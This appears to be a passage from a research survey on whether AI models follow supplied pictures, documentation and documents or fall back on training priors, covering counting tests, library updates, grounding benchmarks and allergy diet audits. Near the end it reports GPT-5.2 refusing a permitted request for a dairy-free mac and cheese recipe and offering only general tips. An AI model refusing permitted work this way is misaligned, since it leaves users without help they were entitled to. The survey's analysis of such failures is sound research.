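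### Familiar counts in newer models

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more varied test with 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows a familiar subject with the usual number of some part, and the other shows it with a different number, such as a giraffe with one head and a giraffe with five. The 16 models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and in the main test all of them answered multiple-choice questions without extended reasoning.

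The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures use the majority vote of 25 people per picture, which cancels out individual mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, fewer than two much smaller models with public weights. A high score on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model counts what is in the picture.

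On the altered pictures, 39.1% of the answers gave the usual count and 11.4% gave some other wrong number. Errors from poor counting alone should be more spread out. The models gave the usual count more often when the researchers had removed something, such as one of a dog's four legs (about two thirds of the time), than when they had added something (22% to 36%).

Accuracy on altered pictures was much higher in *CounterCount* than the 17% that Vo and colleagues found. This may be because most of the models are newer, or because the test items differ. Accuracy ranged from 20% for insects and similar animals to 82% for houses, so the choice of subjects alone could change the average substantially. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the gap, because accuracy was almost as high (46.8%) when the models had to supply the number themselves.

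Alzahrani and colleagues then tried four ways to make the models count. They blurred everything except the parts in question to make the subject harder to recognise. They warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what was visible. They turned on extended reasoning in four of the models. Finally, they made some attention heads put more weight on the relevant part of the picture.

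The attention method adds log α to the score that a head computes for a piece of the picture, before softmax turns the scores into weights. This multiplies the piece's weight by α before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If a head gives 10% of its attention to a dog's legs, setting α = 2 raises that share to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

Each method raised average accuracy on the altered pictures by only 3 to 5 points. The attention result is also a best case, because the researchers needed to know in advance where the relevant parts were and kept the best of 12 settings for each model.

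Removing the background had a larger effect in the earlier study. Vo and colleagues cut the animals and logos out of their backgrounds and simplified the boards and flags, which raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. The background had evidently helped the models recognise the subject and recall its usual count. But a subject that fills more of the picture may also be easier to count, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

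### Examples as a test of ability

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used examples in the prompt to test whether a model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, they showed the model pictures of other animals, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, and gave the correct number of legs for each. A few examples can't teach a model to see, so if they correct the error, the model could probably count legs already.

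The researchers used five tasks: counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces and the relative position of objects. They mixed ordinary and altered pictures among the examples and balanced the answers where possible, so that a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the most common answer. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture.

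The counting results are less clear. The same model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. The examples may have made it more likely to give unusual numbers for any animal, so part of the gain could come from this bias rather than from reading the images more accurately.

A second experiment supports the idea that recognising the animal causes errors. The researchers identified the pieces of the picture whose internal representation corresponded to the familiar subject, such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model answered. Gemma-4-31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8% without any examples. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen pieces was less effective.

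Examples helped less with four or five legs than with smaller numbers. They also gave no consistent benefit when the model had to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, where it had no prior expectation to override. Some errors therefore come from poor counting, which examples don't reliably fix.

Vo and colleagues reported that examples didn't help. They showed models altered animals such as five-legged pumas, and some of the reasoning models questioned whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and examples, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Model size may be part of the reason, since Wang and colleagues found much smaller gains in Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

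### When the picture wins

Models sometimes follow a picture over what they learned in training. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, altered the colours of everyday objects in pictures, making a strawberry blue, for example, and the relative sizes of pairs of objects, making a fly larger than a strawberry. They asked three models with about 7 billion weights questions about the pictures, such as "What color is this strawberry?" All three models answered correctly more than 80% of the time, nearly as often as with ordinary pictures.

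The researchers also asked "What color are most strawberries?" while showing the blue one. The right answer here is red, whatever the picture shows. Accuracy on these colour questions fell from about 85% with ordinary pictures to between 38% and 47% with the altered ones, and the models often gave the colour in the picture instead.

It is not certain why models follow the picture here but not in the counting tests. The reason may be that colour covers most of the object, whereas an extra leg is a small detail that the model has to find and count. Most of these objects also came from pictures with white backgrounds, and Vo and colleagues found that models rely less on memory when backgrounds are removed. Models can still get colours wrong, though, since Wang and colleagues found that examples improved answers about oddly coloured animals too.

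To steer the models, Golovanevsky and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity after the "this" question and after the "most" question for every altered picture, then averaged the difference over all the pictures. Adding this average to the activity in selected middle and late layers pushes an answer towards the picture, and subtracting it pushes the answer towards memory.

The steering changed 92.5% of the colour answers and 74.6% of the size answers from the remembered one to the one in the picture. It changed only about 53% of colour answers and 42% of size answers from the one in the picture to the remembered one. It also shifted attention towards the picture much more than changing the question did. Steering can therefore change how much these small models rely on the picture or on memory, but it requires access to their internals and a set of contrasting questions.

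### Software that has changed since training

Programs rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. Maintainers rename functions, change their parameters and remove old ones after a model's training has ended, so the model has learned an older version of the library. Researchers therefore don't have to invent an altered version.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 such updates from widely used Python libraries. All came out after December 2023, too late for the 11 tested models to have learned them in training. These models are small or old by current standards, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the models to write a short program using the updated function. One prompt only briefly described the change, and another added the full documentation.

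With the description alone, 74.6% of programs made at least some use of the update, and 42.6% of those ran without an error. With full documentation, the figures rose to 92.9% and 66.4%. Multiplying each pair shows that roughly 32% of all programs both used the update and ran in the first case, and 62% in the second.

Some results went against the average. For functions whose parameters had changed, only 14% of CodeLlama-13B's programs ran when it was given documentation, compared with 42% without it. Changed parameters were also the hardest kind of update overall. A model can copy a new function name from the prompt and still use the parameters it learned in training.

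The researchers then asked the models to reason first and to check their own code against the documentation before answering. This raised the share of programs that ran from 66% to 74%, mostly thanks to the check. (The paper calls this an 11% improvement, which is relative to the earlier figure and not a gain of 11 percentage points.)

Even with these instructions, 195 programs did not use the update. GPT-4o mini wrote one of them when asked to use `unique_values`, a new function in the NumPy library. The model had evidently processed the new name, since it named a variable `unique_values`, but it still called the older function `unique`.

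Another 781 programs used the update and still failed to run. The study's analysis attributes 47.9% of these failures to syntax errors and other problems unrelated to the update, so they can't all be counted as cases where the model followed its training instead of its input. The study also has no matching set of programs that use unchanged functions, so it can't show how often the same models would have failed anyway.

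In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by naming the exact versions of several libraries that a program had to work with. CodeLlama-13B and another small model solved fewer than 1% of these tasks at the first attempt. All the models did better when adapting a working program than when writing one from scratch. A version number doesn't describe what the version contains, so a failure may only mean that the model never learned how the versions differ. Supplying relevant documents or examples helped in part, but models sometimes copied the examples too closely.

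### Invented changes to Python

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on pairs of prompts. The models first solved an ordinary programming problem, then got the same problem with a statement that a function or operator in their solution no longer existed. Some prompts also named a replacement with the same behaviour. A program counted as following memory if it still used the removed function or operator.

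All three models mostly followed memory, but the larger two followed the prompt more often than the smallest. The reverse happened when Bae and colleagues gave the same models false capitals. The smallest accepted a plain false statement 48% of the time, and the largest less than 1%. Avoiding a function requires finding another way to solve the problem, which larger models are better at, whereas accepting a false capital only requires copying a word. Offering a replacement didn't make it easier to avoid the old function. The 8-billion model often used both functions, and programs that followed the prompt were less likely to be correct than when the prompt only announced a removal.

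These models were not obviously wrong to rely on what they learned in training. They were least likely to follow the prompt when it falsely claimed that Python had abolished its basic operators. Real updates, with their real documentation, are a better test of whether a model uses the information it should.

Bae and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would follow the prompt or memory. They trained it on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then applied it to code. In most layers its accuracy was close to 50%, the level of guessing. The 80.65% accuracy reported in the abstract comes from the best layer of the largest model, so it is an upper limit rather than a typical result.

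The researchers had little success steering the models by shifting their internal activity in the direction that separated the two kinds of answer. When they applied the direction found in the question-answering tests to code, the 8-billion-parameter model switched sources in 12.6% of cases. (The abstract calls this figure an improvement over a random baseline, but the body of the paper gives it as the success rate.) Changing one colour word in an answer seems to be much easier than changing how a model writes a whole program.

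### Missed, overridden or distrusted

A model that gives the familiar answer to an altered item may have failed to detect the change, detected it but followed the familiar pattern anyway, or treated it as a mistake by the user. All three produce the same wrong answer, so accuracy on pairs of original and altered items can't distinguish them. Counting how many errors match the familiar answer can't either, since it only shows that the errors aren't random.

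For puzzles, the best evidence suggests that the Qwen3 models, at least, override the changed condition, since their reasoning usually reflected it before going wrong. This assumes that the written reasoning shows what the model understood. A model may repeat the words "permanently infertile" without having worked out what they imply.

A more direct check would be to ask about the change itself in a separate copy of the conversation, as Zhu and Yuan did with standing rules. If a model answers correctly that the rabbits will never breed but still produces Fibonacci numbers, it has overridden the condition. The yes–no question about four-legged animals comes close to such a check for images, and the models mostly answered it incorrectly. But it mentions the usual number of legs, which may encourage the familiar answer.

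The picture tests suggest that the errors have more than one cause. Giving the models examples and blocking familiar cues corrected many answers, so the larger models often had the ability to see the change but didn't use it. Errors at higher counts don't require either of the memory-based explanations, since the models also miscount plain shapes.

Distrust is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because a researcher can tell the model that the change is deliberate. Alzahrani and colleagues did nearly this when they warned models about altered images, and accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Distrust therefore explains little of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images. On altered mathematics problems, the best hint added 10 to 13 points, so distrust could explain more there.

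The code studies provide the least information about why models depart from their input. They evaluate only the finished program, and a call to an old function looks the same whether the model overlooked the documentation, relied on its training or treated the prompt as unreliable. Official documentation should give a model little reason for doubt, but nobody asked the models to state what had changed.

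The distinction also affects what counts as a good answer. When a question seems to contain a typing error, a model can point this out, answer the question as written and also give the answer to the usual version. A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives this reply no more credit than a correct answer from a model that detected nothing unusual.

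## Benchmarks of answers drawn from supplied documents

Benchmarks of this kind check whether the supplied document supports what the model wrote. People who give a model a document often want a summary, an explanation or a comparison rather than a single name or number. Such an answer can't be counted as coming either from memory or from the document, because it may contain twenty claims and nobody has edited the document to contradict what the model knows.

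### Checking an answer claim by claim

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,719 human-written requests about documents from the web. The documents average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. Every prompt includes an instruction to use only the document, and none of the requests requires expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning.

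A second model, called the judge, then compares the answer with the document. One of the judge prompts illustrates the task with a document that describes apples as red fruits and bananas as yellow fruits. This document supports the sentence "Apples are red" and contradicts "Bananas are green." It neither supports nor contradicts "Bananas are cheaper than apples," and "Enjoy your fruit!" doesn't need support.

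An answer passes only if the supplied documents support every claim that needs support. Even a true claim can make an answer fail if the documents don't support it. If someone asks which famous economists a document mentions, a model that adds Keynes fails unless the document mentions him.

Long answers are more likely to fail under this rule. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims passes 90% of the time and one with 15 claims only 74% of the time. A model could raise its score by writing less, so the judges also check whether the answer is eligible, meaning that it deals with the request. If a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply that the company faced challenges. The document supports that reply, but the benchmark counts it as a failure because it is useless to the user. In the original version,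 an answer was ruled ineligible only if all three judges agreed. The check lowered scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost first place as a result.

### How good the judges are

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues averaged their verdicts because models tend to favour their own answers, by 3.23% on average in this test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) kept the same requests but used two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

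They tested the new judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. The published rates imply the following counts.

| Judge | Unsupported answers it caught (of 68) | Supported answers it wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini was right about 76% of the answers and GPT-5 about 72%. A judge that passed everything would have been right about 79% of them, though it would have caught nothing. (This is why the researchers chose judges by a measure that gives both kinds of answer equal weight.)

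If the judges made these errors at the same rate for every model, a model with only supported answers would score about 78%, and one with only unsupported answers would still score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may then be much closer to the practical maximum than it looks. But the rates can't be the same for every model, because o4-mini scored only 29.3%, well below 42%, and ineligible answers probably don't explain the whole difference.

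Changing the judges can also change scores a lot. LLM Stats' public listing, *FACTS Grounding*, gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of 85.3%, probably under the original judges. The model scored 69.9% under the new ones.

The table shows some of the December 2025 scores, alongside each model's accuracy on a separate set of difficult factual questions that it had to answer from memory. Developers have since released stronger models.

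| Model | Answers that passed with a document | Correct answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

The four highest scores went to models from the two companies that supplied the judges, and the judges no longer included a Claude model. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the whole ranking. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 is about 7 points, twice the average favouritism that Jacovi and colleagues measured, and GPT-5.1 scored poorly even though one of the judges was a closely related model.

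More worryingly, the judge may share the answering model's prior. Both have learned from much the same web text, so if the answer contains a familiar fact that the document lacks, the judge may accept it because it is true. One judge prompt forbids using world knowledge unless it is trivial, but following that instruction requires the judge to set aside what it learned in training, which is the same ability being tested in the answering model. Averaging two judges doesn't help when both make the same mistake. Some of the unsupported answers that the judges passed may contain such familiar facts, but the published error rates don't distinguish these from other unsupported claims.

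### Support doesn't show where an answer came from

A model might also have recalled an answer from training even when the document supports it. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that their documents may be in the training data, and give three reasons why the benchmark is still useful: the requests are new, models don't learn to stick to a document in pretraining, and all the leading models have learned from large amounts of web text.

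The last reason helps justify the ranking, but it doesn't justify concluding that a high-scoring model took its answers from the document, because a judge can't tell those answers from remembered ones.

The table's two columns are evidence against the idea that memory drives the scores. o3 scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in the test without documents, but passed about half as often as Gemini when given them. Good recall may even lower scores, since a model that recalls more about a subject has more to add from memory.

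### Knowledge that exists only in the input

Researchers can largely avoid this problem by making the document new to the model. Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University did this in CL-bench (February 2026). Experts wrote 500 contexts by inventing material, altering real material, or using recent and obscure sources. A context might be the legal system of an imaginary country or the manual for an unfamiliar product. The inputs average about 10,000 tokens.

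GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the full set of 1,899 tasks with their contexts, but only 0.9% of 1,000 of those tasks when the researchers removed the contexts. So memory alone can explain almost none of the successes on this benchmark, unlike on FACTS Grounding.

The tasks fall into four categories:

- reasoning with specialist knowledge, such as judging a case under invented laws
- applying a system of rules, such as a new game or programming language
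- carrying out a procedure, such as a workflow from a manual
- working out a pattern from data, or acting in a simulated environment

In one task, a user wants a drone to make an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and asks for a function that skips the safety checks. The supplied documentation contains no such function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use one, but the safe alternative it wrote left out the required request for airspace and did not fill in which drone to send or where to send it.

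Ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 ranked ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 21.1%, and GPT-5.2, which solved 18.1%. Gemini 3 Pro solved 15.8%. The fourth category was the hardest, at about 12%. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

All-or-nothing marking also lowers the scores. Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements per task, and a solution has to meet every one. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, independently of the others, would solve only 24% of the tasks.

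GPT-5.1 was both the judge and the top scorer. Its verdicts agreed with two other models' more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts found more than 90% of them accurate. If these figures refer to whole tasks, they are weaker evidence of the judge's reliability than they seem, because a judge that marked every solution as failing would be correct about 83% of the time.

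Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed solutions by type of error, and many fell under several types. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failed solutions ignored something in the context, 60% to 66% misused it, and 33% to 46% broke a formatting rule. Models with higher overall scores tended to ignore the context less often, but they misused it about as often as the others.

"Ignored" here describes only what is missing from the answer. The passage may still have affected the model, and prior knowledge may not have interfered. Solving rates fell from roughly 25–35% for contexts under 4,000 tokens to 5–10% for most models above 32,000, so many failures may come from difficulty handling a lot of new material. The results also don't separate contexts that contradict real knowledge from those that are only unfamiliar, so they can't be used to measure how much of the difficulty comes from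 a knowledge conflict.

### When the document doesn't contain the answer

FACTS Grounding and CL-bench both supply everything the model needs, so "I don't know" is never a correct answer. In real use, the document often lacks the answer. FaithEval, a 2025 benchmark by Ming and colleagues, tests this case and two others. In the unanswerable condition, the model should say that the context lacks the answer. In the inconsistent condition, the context supports incompatible answers, and the model should report the disagreement. In the counterfactual condition, the context contradicts common knowledge, and the model should still give the context's answer.

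Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, object that benchmarks usually test different conditions with different questions, so a model may do worse in one condition because the questions there are harder. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, released in October 2026, has 3,344 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair go with the same question, but only one contains enough information to answer it. For instance, one passage dates the start of compulsory schooling in Massachusetts to 1852, and its partner is identical except that it leaves out the state and the year.

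The prompt tells models to answer only from the document and otherwise to write "I don't know". Four of the measures are:

over-answering = share of insufficient documents after which the model gives any answer

over-abstention = share of sufficient documents after which it says it doesn't know

leakage = share of insufficient documents after which it gives the correct answer

strict accuracy = share of pairs in which it answers correctly with the sufficient document and abstains with the other

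Zhang and colleagues tested 27 models with public weights. They tested 12 of these both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 39 sets of results. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
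| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

Over-answering was more common than over-abstention in 34 of the 39 sets, though the paper's text gives 35. Reasoning increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 models tested both with and without it, but the best overall result came from one of the two exceptions.

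The scoring rule determines which version of Qwen3.6-27B ranks higher. When the document was sufficient, the model answered 81.4% of questions correctly with reasoning and 78.5% without it. A benchmark made only of answerable questions would therefore rank the reasoning version higher, even though its strict accuracy is much lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training causes the problem, because developers often reward correct answers and treat "I don't know" like any wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the reward.

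They also link over-answering to internal knowledge, but correct recall seems to account for less than half of it. Depending on the model family, only 15% to 41% of the answers that models gave to insufficient documents were correct. The leakage figure is also only a rough measure of memory. In about a quarter of the pairs, the sufficient document is counterfactual and the "correct" answer is false, so a model that recalls the real fact is marked wrong and isn't counted as leaking. In other pairs, a model may have worked out the answer from what remained in the document.

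The counterfactual pairs give the clearest evidence that prior knowledge affects the answers, because another set of pairs asks the same questions about true documents. When the document contained enough information to answer, Gemma-4-31B answered 85.5% of these questions correctly from true documents but only 42.1% from counterfactual ones. With counterfactual documents, it abstained on 13.3% of the questions and gave some other answer to the remaining 44.6%. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 34.5%. In the three-regime study, agreement with a lone false sentence was nearly total. The models here followed counterfactual documents far less often, even though the prompt explicitly restricted them to the document.

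### Mixing examples of answering and abstaining

Zhang and colleagues then trained smaller models with rewards that depended on whether the document was sufficient to answer the question. When it was insufficient, the model received +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. When it was sufficient, the model received +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

Suppose the model puts the chance that the document is sufficient at s, and would then answer correctly with probability r. Answering earns s × r − (1 − s) on average, and abstaining earns 1 − 2s. Answering is better when

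s > 2 / (r + 3)

For r = 0.8, the threshold is about 53%, so answering benefits the model only when the document is more likely than not to be sufficient.

The choice of training examples mattered as much as the reward. In one run, the sufficient documents were all paired with questions that combine several facts, and the insufficient ones with questions about a single fact. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 63% of the several-fact questions whose documents were insufficient, and abstained on 62% of the single-fact questions whose documents were sufficient. When the researchers reversed the pairing, the errors also reversed and became larger. The model had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking the documents for evidence.

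Training on both documents for each question removed most of this. The same model's strict accuracy rose from 30% to 61% on questions that needed several facts and from 40% to 75% on those that needed one. Strict accuracy fell to zero when the training data had only insufficient documents, and both Llama models answered almost every question when it had only sufficient ones. A roughly even mix worked best, and scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following changed little.

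Paired training helped less when a document contradicted what the model had already learned. On counterfactual documents that contained enough information to answer, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 47%, still far below the 86% it reached on true documents for the same questions.

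## Recipes and diets: excluded ingredients that come back

Recipes are a practical test of how well a model follows its input. A request may name ingredients to use and to leave out, which can conflict with what the model has learned usually goes into the dish. Anyone can check the answer by reading its ingredients, and a mistake can make somebody ill.

### Fifty-six diets for people with allergies

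Niszczota and Rybicka (2023), in *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for 56 diets for imaginary people with food allergies. The diets covered 14 allergens, from nuts and milk to celery and lupin. The prompts had four levels. The "baseline" prompts gave no further details, while others asked for a diet that avoided two allergens or was low in calories. The researchers ran the prompts on 28 January 2023, and a dietitian judged the results.

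Niszczota told Fox News that four of the 56 diets (7.1%) contained a forbidden allergen. In each case, ChatGPT had put almond milk in a nut-free diet. Mistakes about portions and calories were more common.

The figure of 7.1% may be misleadingly low. Fourteen allergens at four levels make 56 combinations, so the researchers may have requested one diet for each. Then only a handful had to be free of nuts, and most of those could still have included them.

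The two-allergen level may also have caused some of the errors, though the published counts don't show where the almond milk appeared. Almond milk is a common substitute for milk, so excluding milk could make a nut product more likely, much as blocking one token raises the probability of the others.

### Newer audits ask different questions

No one seems to have published a repeat of this audit with current chatbots. Later reviews, such as *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025) and *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, still cite the 56 diets as their evidence on allergies.

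The closest recent test concerns phenylketonuria, a condition in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein. Patients still need a small, measured amount of it. In February 2026, *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 on eight simulated cases, with two kinds of prompt. Of the 48 plans, 36 provided less phenylalanine than prescribed. Dietitians rated the plans higher when the prompt included clinical details, but their overall ratings didn't differ between the chatbots.

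These errors are the opposite of including almond milk in a nut-free diet, because most plans contained too little of the restricted substance. The chatbots may have been overcautious, or they may have estimated the amounts badly. Either way, hitting a target amount is a different task from leaving a food out completely.

Another 2026 study, *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, also measured nutrients rather than exclusions, using meal plans that five free chatbots wrote for imaginary 15-year-olds.

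*Med-Diet* reports that older models suggested forbidden foods. GPT-4o suggested kelp soup, which is high in iodine, for patients with an overactive thyroid, and Llama-3.3-70B suggested seafood for patients with gout. The models had to infer from each patient's condition which foods to exclude, which is harder than following an instruction to avoid nuts.

Current chatbots probably put almond milk in nut-free diets less often than ChatGPT did in January 2023, because models have become much better at following instructions, but nobody has published a count. The test with macarons and a tree-nut allergy gives some reason for caution, since GPT-5-mini sometimes answered such questions wrongly even when its input contained the decisive fact.

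### What 7.1% leaves out

All 56 diets in the 2023 audit were for people with allergies. Even the "baseline" prompts, which left out extra details, asked for an allergen to be excluded, so the audit can't show how often the same foods would have appeared in ordinary diets. A large, up-to-date audit would still need that comparison.

An audit of allergy diets alone can't show how much an instruction to exclude an ingredient changes ChatGPT's output. Suppose nuts appear in 7% of the diets that are supposed to exclude them. If nuts appear in 60% of ordinary diets, the instruction prevents most of the violations that would otherwise occur. If they appear in 7% of ordinary diets, the instruction has no effect on the rate, and if they appear in only 3%, it could even have made nuts more likely.

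The baseline also differs between allergens. Few ordinary meal plans contain lupin, a legume, so a diet without lupin is weak evidence that a chatbot followed the instruction. A diet for somebody with a milk allergy is a much better test because milk, butter and cheese are so common. In the terms used for the forbidden-word experiments, semantic pressure is low for lupin and high for milk. An average over 14 allergens mixes easy tests with hard ones, so it depends on how many of each the researchers included.

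For a user with an allergy, the violation rate matters whatever its cause. The baseline is needed only to work out how much the instruction raised or lowered that rate.

The test in *CURATe* (2024) is closer to ordinary conversation. In one type of case, a user's first message mentions a severe allergy along with three harmless facts, such as an interest in marine biology. In the fifth turn, the user asks for a recommendation that the allergy should affect. Running each conversation again without the allergy would supply the missing baseline.

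### What went wrong in individual outputs

Single recipes can't show how often models make mistakes, but they show how much the mistakes differ. The most likely explanation for the almond milk is that ChatGPT failed to identify it as forbidden. The diets were otherwise suitable for people who avoid nuts, and the drink's name doesn't contain the word "nut". If ChatGPT had correctly answered a separate question about almond milk and nut allergies, there would have to be another explanation.

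In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked a model for a recipe that used milk, beef and rice. The model wrote a casserole recipe with all three and added cheddar, butter, salt, pepper and an optional dash of paprika. These additions are hard to call a mistake, because the prompt didn't rule out other ingredients and a casserole of only milk, beef and rice would be bland.

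*Large Language Models as Sous Chefs* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of error in GPT-3 models. When asked for mini apple pies, a model wrote a recipe for one large pie. The word "mini" seems to have had no effect, which would make this a case of ignored input, but only a comparison with recipes for plain apple pie could confirm that. The paper reports the same drift towards a more generic dish whether or not the prompt included example recipes or a list of ingredients, but gives no count.

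GPT-5.2's answer to a task in CL-bench is the hardest to classify. Dou and colleagues gave the model the rules of a food company's recipe assistant. Its recipes could never include peanuts or dairy, had to use at least one of the company's products, and had to take less than 15 minutes to prepare. A user then asked for help with an oxtail "mac and cheese" for Thanksgiving and supplied a recipe containing butter, half-and-half and cheddar.

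GPT-5.2 replied that it couldn't help with a dish that is inherently made with dairy. It also declined to suggest milk alternatives that imitate a cheese sauce. Instead it gave general advice, such as browning the oxtail until it is nearly mahogany. The experts who wrote the task wanted a complete dairy-free version, with ingredients, steps and the number of servings.

No excluded ingredient came back, so an audit that counted only allergens would give this answer a perfect score. Of the four explanations, ignored input fits best, though it applies to the instructions about writing a recipe rather than the ban on dairy. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model treated its refusal as the end of the task. Prior knowledge may also have contributed, since mac and cheese nearly always contains cheese and GPT-5.2 treated the usual version of the dish as the only one.

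None of these outputs clearly shows a model leaving out the forbidden ingredient at first and then using it later in the same recipe. To find such cases, an audit has to record where in the recipe the ingredient appears, as well as whether it does.

### Where the extra ingredients come from

Cheddar and butter are typical of a creamy casserole, which suggests that the model added them based on what it learned in training. Kvapil and Fajčík (2025), in *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, looked for the sources of such ingredients. They had Mixtral, a model with public weights, write recipes for 20 dishes, from coleslaw to Thai green curry. They also collected 18 web recipes for each dish, and annotators searched these for every ingredient Mixtral had used.

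Of 247 ingredients, only eight had no exact match in any of the 18 pages for their dish. They included black beans in chilli con carne, mustard in coleslaw and yellow bell pepper in paella. The researchers searched again with the missing ingredient added to the search terms, and found a matching recipe for each of the eight. They conjecture that Mixtral uses only ingredients it has seen in its training data.

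That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers didn't have Mixtral's training data, and finding a page online doesn't prove that the model learned from it. The second search was very likely to succeed, because somebody has probably published a chilli recipe with almost any bean. A useful control would have been to add random but plausible ingredients to the same dishes and see how often a search found those too. The researchers also picked the best of five recipes for each dish, partly by how few faulty ingredients or instructions it had, which probably removed some of the strangest inventions.

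The results make it unlikely that Mixtral copied whole recipes from these pages. An average page had an exact match for only about 39% of the ingredients, while five pages together covered nearly all of them. The cooking steps were harder to match than the ingredients, and annotators found no exact match for 29 steps (8.1%). This is consistent with Mixtral having learned which ingredients often go with a dish and combining them in new ways.

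If that is right, models bring back excluded ingredients and add unlisted ones because both belong to the usual version of the dish. The Mixtral study can't confirm this because it didn't exclude any ingredients. A direct test would compare the ingredients a model adds to a supplied list with those it uses when given only the dish's name.

### Three measures for a recipe test

Let G be the set of ingredients the user supplied, R the set of ingredients the recipe uses, and F the family of ingredients the user excluded. A family contains every food that the exclusion covers, so the dairy family includes butter, whey and cheddar as well as milk. Then

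share of given ingredients used = (number of ingredients in both G and R) / (number in G)

unlisted ingredients = number of ingredients in R but not in G

exclusion violations = number of ingredients in both R and F

Not counting the water for the rice, the casserole contains eight ingredients: rice, beef, milk, cheddar, butter, salt, pepper and paprika. The table shows how it scores against the real request and against an invented one, in which the user supplies only beef and rice and asks for a recipe without dairy.

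| Measure | Use milk, beef and rice | Use beef and rice, no dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of given ingredients used | 3/3 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Unlisted ingredients | 5 | 6 |
| Exclusion violations | none possible | 3 (milk, cheddar, butter) |

Searching the recipe for the word "dairy" would find no violations, and searching for "milk" would find only one. Counting every ingredient in the dairy family finds all three. For an allergy, though, the most important measure is the share of recipes with at least one violation, since one is enough to cause a reaction.

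*Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a dietary assistant that distinguishes between requests to exclude certain ingredients, to prefer certain ingredients, and to use only the ingredients listed. Adding an unlisted ingredient violates only the last kind of request. Test designers also have to decide in advance whether salt, pepper and oil count as unlisted ingredients.

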